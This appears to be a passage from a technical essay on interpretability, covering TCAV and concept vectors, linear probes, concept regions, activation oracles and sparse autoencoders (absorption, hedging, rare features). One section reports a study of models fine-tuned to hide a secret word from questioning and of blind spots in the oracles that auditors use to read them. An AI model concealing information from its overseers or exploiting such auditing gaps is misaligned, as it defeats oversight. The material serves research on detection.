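TCAV treats the CAV as the direction in which the network represents the concept, so its score can be wrong when the two directions differ. Suppose a later layer computes $-h_1 + 3h_2$ from the two entries in the unequal-noise example. When the concept becomes stronger along $(1,1)$, the output rises in proportion to $-1 + 3 = 2$, so the TCAV score should be 1. Along the probe's direction, $(4,1)$, the output changes in proportion to $-4 + 3 = -1$, so the score is 0. The researcher would conclude that the concept lowers the output, when it raises it. Pahde and colleagues built a similar case in which the output did not depend on the concept. The sensitivity they measured with a filter still changed as they rotated the noise, while the sensitivity they measured with the pattern was correctly zero.

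They also tried to train networks to stop relying on the timestamp by penalising sensitivity along a CAV. In VGG16, the share of the network's reliance that fell on the timestamp area dropped from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern, but only to between 0.54 and 0.60 with four kinds of filter. In two other networks, using a filter or the pattern made little difference to this share. Patterns seem better for changing a concept, but a pattern is still one vector, and it depends on which examples were averaged.

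A probe may also read information that has little to do with what the network does next. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced part of each layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B with a sparse model, then traced which of its units contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which contributed to the most likely next token. Switching off the units that contributed only to the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Switching off those that contributed only to the token always changed the token but barely changed the score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where switching off the probe-only units changed 25% of the tokens.

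Some of this separation follows from the design, because Palit and colleagues sorted the units by what each one contributed to. The shared units also mattered, since switching them off lowered the toxicity score to 36.5 and changed 38% of the tokens. A representation of toxicity that does not affect the next token could still affect later ones. But the results show that lowering a probe's score is poor evidence of a change in what the model writes.

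### Other layers, other examples, other contexts

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested whether CAVs for the same concept agree across layers. They call two CAVs consistent if adding the first one in an earlier layer has the same effect as adding the second one in a later layer, for every input. If $f$ computes the later activation from the earlier one, this means

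$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2.$$

They proved that, for smooth functions, this is possible only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a function with period $v_1$, which is unlikely in a real network. In ResNet-50, an image network, they could not find a consistent pair for stripes even by optimising the second vector directly. They speculate that CAVs in different layers represent different components of a concept.

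However, failing this test is weak evidence for separate components, because almost any non-linear layer will fail it. If a layer has only one input signal and squares it, adding 1 to an input of 0 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of 3 raises it by 7.

The disagreements between TCAV scores are more of a problem in practice. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images of coloured shapes, and CAVs for the shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer they tested. But for the class "solid red squares", the TCAV scores suggested that crosses made the class more likely in one layer and less likely in the next. In ResNet-50, the stripes CAV was over 96% accurate in every layer they tested, but only the scores in the last of these layers indicated that stripes made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely. Total disagreement was rare, but in 23% of concept-class combinations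 for the synthetic images, and 14% for ResNet-50, at least a quarter of the layers with significant scores disagreed with the rest. Accurate CAVs in neighbouring layers can therefore give different results.

A CAV's accuracy also depends on the counterexamples used to train it. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for medical concepts, such as irregular streaks, in a network that detects melanoma. With random images as counterexamples, the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate, so a researcher might have concluded that the network barely represented these concepts. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the counterexamples were images that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept.

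Nicolson and colleagues also showed that a CAV can depend on context. When they trained one only on images with the concept on one side, its weights for the other side were close to zero. In a network that had learned the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the one for stripes on the right often scored no better than a random vector. This is partly because a convolutional network's activations have separate entries for each part of the image. Nicolson and colleagues have only preliminary evidence of similar CAVs in transformers. In language models, the clearest case is still the truth probe that worked on affirmative statements and failed on negated ones.

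Collecting examples from every known context helps with detection, but the method still produces only one vector. Suppose a network represents the bridge along $t$ in travel writing and along $e$ in engineering texts, where $t$ and $e$ are perpendicular unit vectors. If 80% of the examples that mention the bridge are travel writing and the rest are engineering texts, the difference between the class averages is $0.8t + 0.2e$. Deleting this direction removes most of the signal from travel writing, but the signal in engineering texts keeps 97% of its length.

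Abdelwahab and colleagues tried to cover many contexts by changing the setting every five examples, from workplaces to sport to politics. But they discarded source passages that were not about people. If a model represents a company's ambition in a different direction from a person's, a probe trained on these examples would be unlikely to learn the company's direction.

### Regions instead of directions

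*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) drops the assumption that a concept has a single direction. Its example is a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Training pushes the network to separate the four animals, but not to put both striped animals on the same side of a line. Suppose tigers are at $(1,1)$, zebras at $(-1,-1)$, lions at $(1,-1)$ and cows at $(-1,1)$. A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but no line separates the striped animals from the plain ones, so a line can classify at most three of the four correctly. The striped and plain animals both average to zero, so the pattern, which is the difference between those averages, gives no direction either.

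They represent the concept as a region of activation space. With equal numbers $N$ of examples and non-examples, the density of the concept at an activation $h$ is

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_i^{-}),$$

where $h_i^{+}$ are the activations of examples, $h_i^{-}$ are those of non-examples, and $\kappa$ is a function that grows as two points get closer. The concept's region is roughly where $\rho$ is positive, so it can consist of separate clusters, one for tigers and one for zebras. In practice, they fit a non-linear classifier to find the boundary more cheaply.

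In networks that classified handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, these regions identified concepts in new examples much more accurately than CAVs did, especially in later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar also replaced the TCAV score with the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. This share correlated at 0.86 to 1.00 with the true share of examples that had the concept, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for TCAV. But that comparison favours the new score, because TCAV measures whether a concept affects the output rather than how often it is present, and a network can represent a concept in every example of a class without using it.

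A region can cover a fragmented concept only if the researcher supplies examples from each fragment. If the examples of stripes are all tigers, the region may leave out zebras. A region also doesn't help count copies that always fire together, because no set of activations can distinguish them from a single direction.

It is also less clear what a region shows about the network. In the layout above, the network may have represented the four animals but not "stripes", and the non-linear classifier may have grouped tigers with zebras on its own. Crabbé and van der Schaar would still count the concept as encoded, because examples and non-examples form different clusters. This standard is looser than a linear probe's, which makes it easier to find a concept that the network does not use.

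### Asking a model to describe activations

All of these methods need labelled examples, so they can't find a concept that nobody thought to look for. Activation oracles avoid this. They are language models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. But an oracle can have gaps too, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*.

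Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned 20 copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game. Each copy had one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and learned not to say it. Of the four copies for each word, two were cooperative and gave clues, while two were strict and refused attempts to extract the word. Within each pair, one copy trained only on game data and the other on an equal mixture of game data and ordinary conversation. Bersia and Gaintseva then trained an oracle on the activations of each copy, and a base oracle on those of the original model. They gave the oracles activations from layer 18 and asked for the secret word.

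Oracles trained on a copy with a given word, such as "leaf", were the worst at recognising that word, though we might expect them to be the best. For cooperative copies trained only on the game, the base oracle named the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word. Counting close associations, such as "banner" for "flag", raises these figures to 99%, 86% and 51%. All the oracles did worse on strict copies, and the differences between them were smaller.

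The blind spot was specific to the word. When Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies with two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracle did the reverse. This may be because "leaf" left a trace in the leaf oracle's training activations whatever the question was, so the trace never helped the oracle choose between answers.

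They argue that these oracles still represent the word internally but fail to turn it into an answer. When the activations came from a copy giving a hint, a probe on a late layer of the oracle identified the word about 93% of the time, versus 20% by chance. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 also did the most to restore the correct word's probability.

Bersia and Gaintseva also trained probes on the activations of the 20 copies themselves. These probes were over 98% accurate, even when the copies were answering unrelated questions such as arithmetic problems. But in cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, examples from the same copy appeared in both the training and the test data. Since each copy has only one word, a probe could succeed by identifying the copy instead of the word. They acknowledge that these scores therefore don't show that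 a probe would find the word in a copy it wasn't trained on. In a further test, they trained probes on one kind of copy and tested them on others, and they report that the probes still detected traces of the word.

The probes inside the oracles appear to have the same weakness, with only two copies for each word. So the evidence that the oracles still represent the word is weaker than the evidence for the blind spot, which comes from their answers rather than from a probe. The study also covers only one base model and five words, so blind spots may be less common elsewhere. But if an oracle doesn't mention a concept when asked about it, an auditor can't conclude that the concept is absent. Even if the oracle does name the concept, the auditor doesn't know how many directions represent it.

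## How a sparse autoencoder splits a concept

Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels and can give several directions to the same concept. But its training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few active latents, and using one latent per concept is often not the best way to achieve that.

### What the loss rewards

For each activation $h$, the encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions $d_i$ in those proportions:

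$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. As Leask and colleagues set it out, the loss adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error, and some designs add a third term that revives unused latents. With the common L1 penalty, the two main terms are

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

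The directions $d_i$ have length 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without activating fewer latents, by lengthening every $d_i$ and shrinking every $z_i$. TopK SAEs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the $k$ most active latents for each input, which also favours reconstructions that need few latents.

Suppose the network has one direction $w$ for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the bridge appears alone with strength $x$. A latent along $w$ with activation $z$ has a loss of $(x - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = x - \lambda/2$. So the latent's activation is slightly lower than the bridge's true strength, and it stays at zero when $x$ is below $\lambda/2$, which means the latent misses the faintest mentions even in this ideal case.

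If the network always writes the bridge along two perpendicular directions at once, with strength $x$ along each, two separate latents would have a total activation of $2x$. One latent along the diagonal between them gives the same reconstruction with a total of $\sqrt{2}x$, or about $1.41x$. The penalty on total activation therefore merges the two copies into one latent, and this loses no information because the copies always occur together.

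Suppose a network represents the Golden Gate Bridge with one direction in travel writing and a perpendicular one in engineering texts. A single latent halfway between them would lose half the squared length of each, so a large enough SAE will give each fragment its own latent. These latents represent the fragments accurately, but nothing in the SAE links them. Someone who reads the texts that activate them might label one "San Francisco sightseeing" and the other "suspension bridges", and a search of the labels for "Golden Gate Bridge" would find neither.

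An SAE can also produce two bridge latents when the network has only one bridge direction. Suppose the bridge, travel writing and engineering texts have the directions $b$, $t$ and $e$, which are perpendicular unit vectors. A travel passage about the bridge has the activation $b + t$, and an engineering passage about it has $b + e$. With separate latents for $b$, $t$ and $e$, each passage activates two latents, for a total activation of 2. With a latent for each combination, each passage activates one latent, for a total of 1.41. The second dictionary needs more latents, since $t$ and $e$ also occur without the bridge, but a large SAE has enough. It may then have no latent for the bridge in general. The number of bridge latents in an SAE is therefore poor evidence of how many bridge directions the network has.

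### Splitting and composition

Larger SAEs have narrower latents. Bricken and colleagues described the first well-known case in 2023, and Leask and colleagues recount it. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

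To test whether a larger dictionary only splits the same latents more finely, Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B. They classed a GPT-2 latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. Adding a novel latent usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction. Adding any other latent usually made it worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

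Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. So a larger dictionary adds new features as well as splitting existing ones.

Some of the other latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, as we would expect if they were combinations. Leask and colleagues tested this by training a second SAE to reconstruct the 49,152 decoder directions of a first one. The second SAE had a dictionary of 2,304 directions and used about four for each reconstruction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The directions for a rugby latent included sport, Ireland and words that start with R.

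The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the first one's directions, so these decompositions leave a lot out. But the parts still seem meaningful. Given their descriptions, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

A search by label misses the parts of a concept that composition places in latents with other names. For example, a search for "Germany" would miss the Einstein latent, although that latent may add part of the Germany direction to the reconstruction.

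### Absorption

Some splits are easy to repair. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". A researcher who finds both can combine them. Feature absorption is harder to spot because a latent that seems to represent a general concept doesn't activate on a few arbitrary examples of it.

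"A is for Absorption" studies spelling because the correct answers are known. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. They trained a probe for each letter and picked the SAE latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's. The SAEs came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. In every SAE, the latents did worse than the probes. When an SAE had few active latents per token, a letter's latent was usually right when it was active but missed many words that started with the letter. In SAEs with many active latents, it caught more of those words but was also active on more words that started with other letters.

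One latent in layer 3 detected words that start with S fairly well, but it was inactive on the token "short". A different latent, for variants of the word "short", was active and carried the information about the first letter instead. This latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount along the probe's direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

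They also proved that absorption lowers the sparsity cost. Take a feature $s$ for "starts with S" and a feature $n$ for "snake", with perpendicular directions of length 1. Every snake token starts with S, so its activation is $s + n$, while a token such as "sun" has the activation $s$. Let $\delta$ measure the amount of absorption, from 0 to 1, and give the two latents these encoder weights and decoder directions:

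$$e_1 = s - \delta n, \quad d_1 = s, \qquad\qquad e_2 = n, \quad d_2 = n + \delta s.$$

On "sun", the first latent has an activation of 1 and the second 0, so the reconstruction is $s$. On "snake", the first has an activation of $1 - \delta$ and the second 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1 - \delta)s + (n + \delta s) = s + n.$$

Both reconstructions are perfect for any $\delta$. If $p_{10}$ is the probability of an S word other than "snake" and $p_{11}$ the probability of "snake", the expected sparsity cost is

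$$p_{10} + p_{11}(2 - \delta),$$

which is lowest at $\delta = 1$, when the S latent is completely inactive on "snake".

The proof is slightly too generous to absorption, because $d_2$ is longer than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, the second latent's activation has to grow to $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, and the cost on "snake" becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$. This still falls as $\delta$ rises, but to 1.41 instead of 1:

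| | S latent on "sun" | S latent on "snake" | Snake latent on "snake" | Total on "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Full absorption | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Suppose 100 tokens in a sample start with S, and five of them are "snake", which has its own latent. The S latent is then active on only the other 95. Even so, every text that activates it contains an S word, and the reconstruction has no error. With a larger dictionary, more S words have their own latents. If those words make up 60 of the 100 tokens, the S latent is active on only 40. This fits what Chanin and colleagues measured in Gemma, where absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

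The proof compares solutions within one family and does not show that training will reach the absorbed one. The paper's toy experiments show that it can. An SAE with four latents, trained on four independent features, recovered all of them. When a specific feature occurred only together with a general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Absorption was partial when the general feature varied in strength. On inputs with both features, the general feature's latent activated at 0.22 instead of 1, and dropped to zero if the feature was somewhat weaker than usual. Some absorption also occurred when the specific feature appeared by itself 5% of the time.

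Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the several hundred language model SAEs they tested. Their measure probably undercounts it, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive and a single other latent to dominate. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already copied the first letter to a later token.

Absorption also makes switching off a latent different from removing its direction. In the snake example, switching off the S latent has no effect on "snake", because the latent was already inactive there. But its decoder direction is still exactly $s$, so removing that direction from every activation removes the S information from "snake" too. A researcher who finds an absorbed latent can therefore use its direction to remove the concept, but can't rely on its activation to detect the concept.

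Reading latents one at a time is unlikely to reveal the gap. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking labels and tests it with three interpretability researchers on the 16,384 latents of a Gemma-2-9b SAE. One latent was active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another only on "state". Each latent's label described its own examples well. A researcher had to compare the two side by side to see that the first was missing "state".

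The three researchers put only 57, 18 and 42 latents in the category for such arbitrary splits. I would not conclude that these splits are rare, because the researchers found only 23% to 44% of those that one of the tool's developers identified by labelling more slowly with help from a language model. The tool may also miss some splits, since by default it compares only latents whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40, and an absorbing latent like the one for "short" might not reach that.

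### Hedging

Absorption gets worse in wider SAEs, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that narrow SAEs have the opposite problem. When an SAE has too few latents for two correlated features, it mixes them into one latent, because reconstructing both imperfectly can give a smaller error than reconstructing only one.

Suppose an SAE has a single latent for two perpendicular features, San Francisco ($s$) and the bridge ($b$), and the bridge never appears without the city. San Francisco appears alone in 20% of activations and with the bridge in 5%, the frequencies in one of their toy experiments. Let the latent point along $\cos\theta\, s + \sin\theta\, b$. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the reconstruction error is lowest when

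$$0.20\cos^2\theta + 0.05(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

is highest, which happens at $\tan 2\theta = 2 \times 0.05/0.20$, or $\theta \approx 13°$. Tilting the latent towards the bridge by this angle reduces the expected error from 0.050 to 0.038. The tilt implies that the bridge component is about 24% as large as the San Francisco one, and the SAE in the experiment learned a latent with a ratio of about a quarter.

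Raising the sparsity penalty does not help here, because the bridge never activates the latent on its own, but it can help if the features are merely positively correlated. If they are anti-correlated, the latent gains a negative component of the missing feature. Fragments of one concept might be anti-correlated because they rarely occur together. In a narrow SAE, the latent for the travel fragment could then point slightly away from the engineering fragment.

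To look for hedging in real SAEs, researchers added 64 latents to an existing SAE, trained it further, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond what would be expected for random directions. They tested widths from 128 to 65,536 on Gemma-2-2B. The movement was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was above zero in all of them. Random directions may be too easy a comparison, because any further training probably moves latents within the part of activation space that the data occupy. The new latents lie there too, so the old directions could move along them even without hedging. The trend with width is therefore better evidence of hedging than the above-zero movement in every SAE.

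In this example, a person who searches for the bridge finds no latent for it, because the only latent is labelled "San Francisco". Steering with that latent would also push the model slightly towards the bridge, which she couldn't tell from the label.

### Tiling a curved concept

The circle of weekdays occupies only two dimensions, but an SAE tends to use more than two latents to represent it. Latent activations can't be negative, so covering both directions along both axes takes four latents. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, those four latents reconstruct every day perfectly, with an average total activation of 1.27. Seven latents, one per day, also do so, with a total activation of 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a separate latent for each day.

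*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies how sparse autoencoders represent days, years, colours, temperatures and other concepts that vary along a curve or surface, which it calls a manifold. It distinguishes three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold. In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the manifold, with almost no overlap. In dilution, many latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

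In one study, researchers trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that reproduced more than 85% of the variance. They rebuilt each manifold from a growing number of its best latents. The reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which suggests dilution. When the concept was calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit and others that tracked the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" correctly describes one of these latents but gives little idea of the representation it belongs to.

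How much this splitting matters depends on the concept. If the days of the week are seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues concluded, one latent per day is a reasonable way to represent them, and a search for "Monday" may miss nothing. A search for "day of the week" could still return only one or two of the seven latents.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found another kind of redundancy in hundreds of SAEs, in which separate latents have almost identical decoder directions. This redundancy was worst among the latents that account for most of the activation, which were also harder to interpret. In the median SAE, which had thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs over 30%. A search by label is therefore least reliable for some of the latents that matter most to the reconstruction.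 A test for near-identical directions would not detect tiling, though, because latents for neighbouring days can point in very different directions.

### Different seeds, different latents

Training an SAE starts from random weights. If SAEs recovered a network's true features, the random seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

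Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. The shared fraction was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training.

The type of SAE also matters, so the 30% figure does not apply to all SAEs. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty, and earlier researchers had found over 90% agreement between small L1 SAEs on GPT-2.

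Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal and licensing texts, and a language model could use that description to predict its activity with a score of 0.91 out of 1. The closest latent in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Someone who searched only the second SAE might never learn that the first latent existed.

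But when a latent fails to reappear, the feature may not be missing. Bhalla and colleagues point out that many different tilings can represent the same manifold, so two SAEs might divide it differently and both be right. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) support this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their synthetic model, SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the space that a multi-dimensional feature occupies but represented it with different latents. In real models, they found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones have little effect individually, and most respond to rare surface patterns in the text.

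This makes seed disagreement less of a problem for explaining a model's typical behaviour. It could still be a problem for finding every representation of a rare concept, because a latent with a small average effect might matter on the few inputs where the concept appears. Searching several SAEs should find more of these latents, but the combined list will also contain many alternative descriptions of the same space, so its length is a poor guide to the number of representations. Whether any conditions guarantee a stable dictionary is a separate mathematical question.

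### Matryoshka SAEs and grouping

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposed a remedy for some of these problems. A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, like Russian dolls, and each one has to reconstruct the activation by itself. If $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the reconstruction part of the loss is the sum

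$$\sum_m \|h - \hat{h}_m\|^2.$$

Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the latent for "starts with S" but not the one for "snake". On a snake token, its error is 1 if the S latent is active and 2 if it isn't. Absorption doesn't increase an ordinary SAE's error in this way, because the snake latent is always available to supply the missing direction.

But the smallest dictionary is also a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. By the same calculation as before, the S latent would tilt only about 3 degrees towards "snake", which accounts for 5% of S words, but further towards a more common word. In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Changing the weight of each nested dictionary in the loss can improve the balance between the two, but it eliminates neither.

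Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report that Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduced absorption, splitting and composition on a standard set of benchmarks, but that redundancy and instability remained. To get a more consistent set of latents, they trained a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B, kept the latents that contributed most to predicting the next token, and trained again with those latents' encoder weights frozen. After seven cycles, 197 of about 65,000 latents had survived the last two selections.

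Each cycle began with copies of the previous winners, so their survival is weaker evidence than if separate runs had found them. The selection is also biased against rare concepts. Martin-Linares and Ling score each latent by a high percentile of its contribution across tokens. If they use the 99th percentile, a latent that is active on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero. A bridge latent would almost certainly be dropped.

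The alternative is to leave the SAE as it is and group its latents afterwards. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle this way, using the similarity of decoder directions to group latents. This similarity is an unreliable guide, because the latents for days on opposite sides of the circle point in nearly opposite directions. With seven evenly spaced latents, the cosine similarity between Monday's and Thursday's is $-0.90$.

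Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by when they are active. They fitted a model that estimates, for each pair, whether activity in one latent makes activity in the other more or less likely, after accounting for how common each is and for all the other latents. They treated strong negative links, as well as positive ones, as evidence that two latents belong to the same concept, because latents that tile a concept rarely occur together. In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, this measure and a simpler one based on how often latents occur together separated the concepts most cleanly, while similarity of decoder directions failed to separate them. When they applied their method to a whole SAE without labels, it recovered known groups and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing.

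The test covered only nine latents, and Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern less clear. Grouping could still help with a search for the bridge. If a researcher has found the travel latent, a strong negative link might lead her to the engineering one, whatever its label, as long as the dictionary contains it.

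## What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Grouping latents can recover all the fragments of a concept only if the dictionary has a latent for each one. But an SAE has a fixed number of latents, and if the network has more features than that, some features will have no latent. Rare features are the most likely to be left out, and omitting them barely changes the usual scores for an SAE.

### Why rare features get no latent

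Suppose a share $p$ of tokens contain a feature, always with strength $x$, and its direction is perpendicular to those of the other features. If the SAE has no latent for it, the reconstruction misses this part of the activation, which adds $x^2$ to the loss on each of those tokens. If it has one, the best activation for the latent is $x - \lambda/2$, as before, and the feature costs only

$$(\lambda/2)^2 + \lambda(x - \lambda/2) = \lambda x - \lambda^2/4.$$

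The difference between the two costs is $(x - \lambda/2)^2$. Averaged over all tokens, the latent therefore saves

$$p\,(x - \lambda/2)^2,$$

which is roughly $p x^2$, the feature's frequency times its squared size, when the feature is strong compared with the penalty. An SAE with $m$ latents gets the lowest loss by giving them to the $m$ features that save the most.

If all features are equally strong, this amounts to a cut-off in frequency. Suppose the cut-off is one token in a million and the Golden Gate Bridge appears on one token in 200,000. If the network represents the bridge in one direction, that direction is active at five times the cut-off frequency and gets a latent. But suppose the network splits the bridge evenly over ten perpendicular directions, one for each of ten contexts. Each direction is then active on only one token in two million, so none of them gets a latent. A single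 latent midway between the ten would capture only a tenth of each one's squared length, so it would save no more than a latent for one direction. A search of this dictionary therefore finds nothing for the bridge, although it finds concepts that are almost five times rarer but not split.

An uneven split is harder to notice. If one direction covers 60% of the mentions and nine others share the rest, the first is active on one token in about 333,000 and gets a latent, while each of the others is active on one token in 4.5 million and gets none. The researcher then finds a bridge latent that works well, with no sign that nine more directions exist.

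An SAE can learn a feature that is four times as rare if it is twice as strong. It also captures copies that always occur together, because it merges them into one latent. The bias is therefore worst for fragmented concepts.

This calculation assumes that features don't overlap and that training finds the best possible dictionary, but it fits what Templeton and colleagues found in 2024. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, yet only about 60% of them had a latent in the SAE with 34 million latents. Chemical elements nearly always had a latent if the training data mentioned them often, and lacked one if it mentioned them rarely. A missing latent doesn't prove that the network has a separate direction for that borough, though, because the network may represent some boroughs as combinations of more general features that the SAE did find.

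### The part an SAE fails to reconstruct

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathbb{E}[h]\|^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average activation. The difference $h - \hat{h}$ is the residual, and a feature without a latent ends up there.

Missing one rare feature hardly changes the size of an SAE's residual. Suppose the average activation contains 20 features of equal strength that barely overlap. The bridge feature, active on one token in 200,000, then accounts for about one four-millionth of the variance. If an SAE explains 71% of the variance, the other 29% could contain more than a million concepts as rare as the bridge.

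Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the residual, and that larger SAEs mostly do poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. Missing features could explain the first result, because a missing feature adds to the residual in proportion to the activation's component along its direction. But other errors could explain it too. If an SAE had every feature but made each latent 10% too weak, the residual would be a tenth of the activation, and a linear function could predict all of it. The predictable part of the residual therefore doesn't measure how many features are left to find.

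### Counting the features an SAE recovers

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't count how many an SAE has missed, but they can with artificial data, where they choose the features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time, to match the size and sparsity of the data. The types were TopK; Matryoshka; BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch instead of for each input; and JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each latent.

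When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The BatchTopK SAE had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents for every input, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

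They also ran a more realistic version, in which the most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, and nearly everything they recovered was among the most common features.

Such a poor search can score so well because some features are active far more often than others. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. TopK found over 1,000 more features than the other SAEs, but its explained variance was about the same.

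A shortage of latents can't explain these gaps, because each SAE had one latent for every feature. So a larger dictionary may not be enough to recover rare features. But the test is also severe. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in size, so 20 active features together add noise of about 0.45 to the reading along any other direction, where an active feature of typical strength reads about 1. A language model layer has thousands of dimensions, which would reduce this noise if the number of features stayed the same, but we don't know how many features a real layer has.

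### Random dictionaries on a real model

For real models, researchers rely on indirect tests. To see how much these tests reveal, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with SAEs that could not learn properly. In the "frozen decoder" version, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values. In the "frozen encoder" version, the encoder weights stayed at theirs, so each latent's response to its input was random apart from its threshold. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

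They used three tests besides explained variance. For interpretability, one language model described a latent and another used the description to predict when that latent was active. For probing, they chose the single latent that best separated examples of a concept from non-examples and measured how accurately a probe could classify them using only that latent. For editing, they swapped latent values between two words, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checked whether the model's output now placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language.

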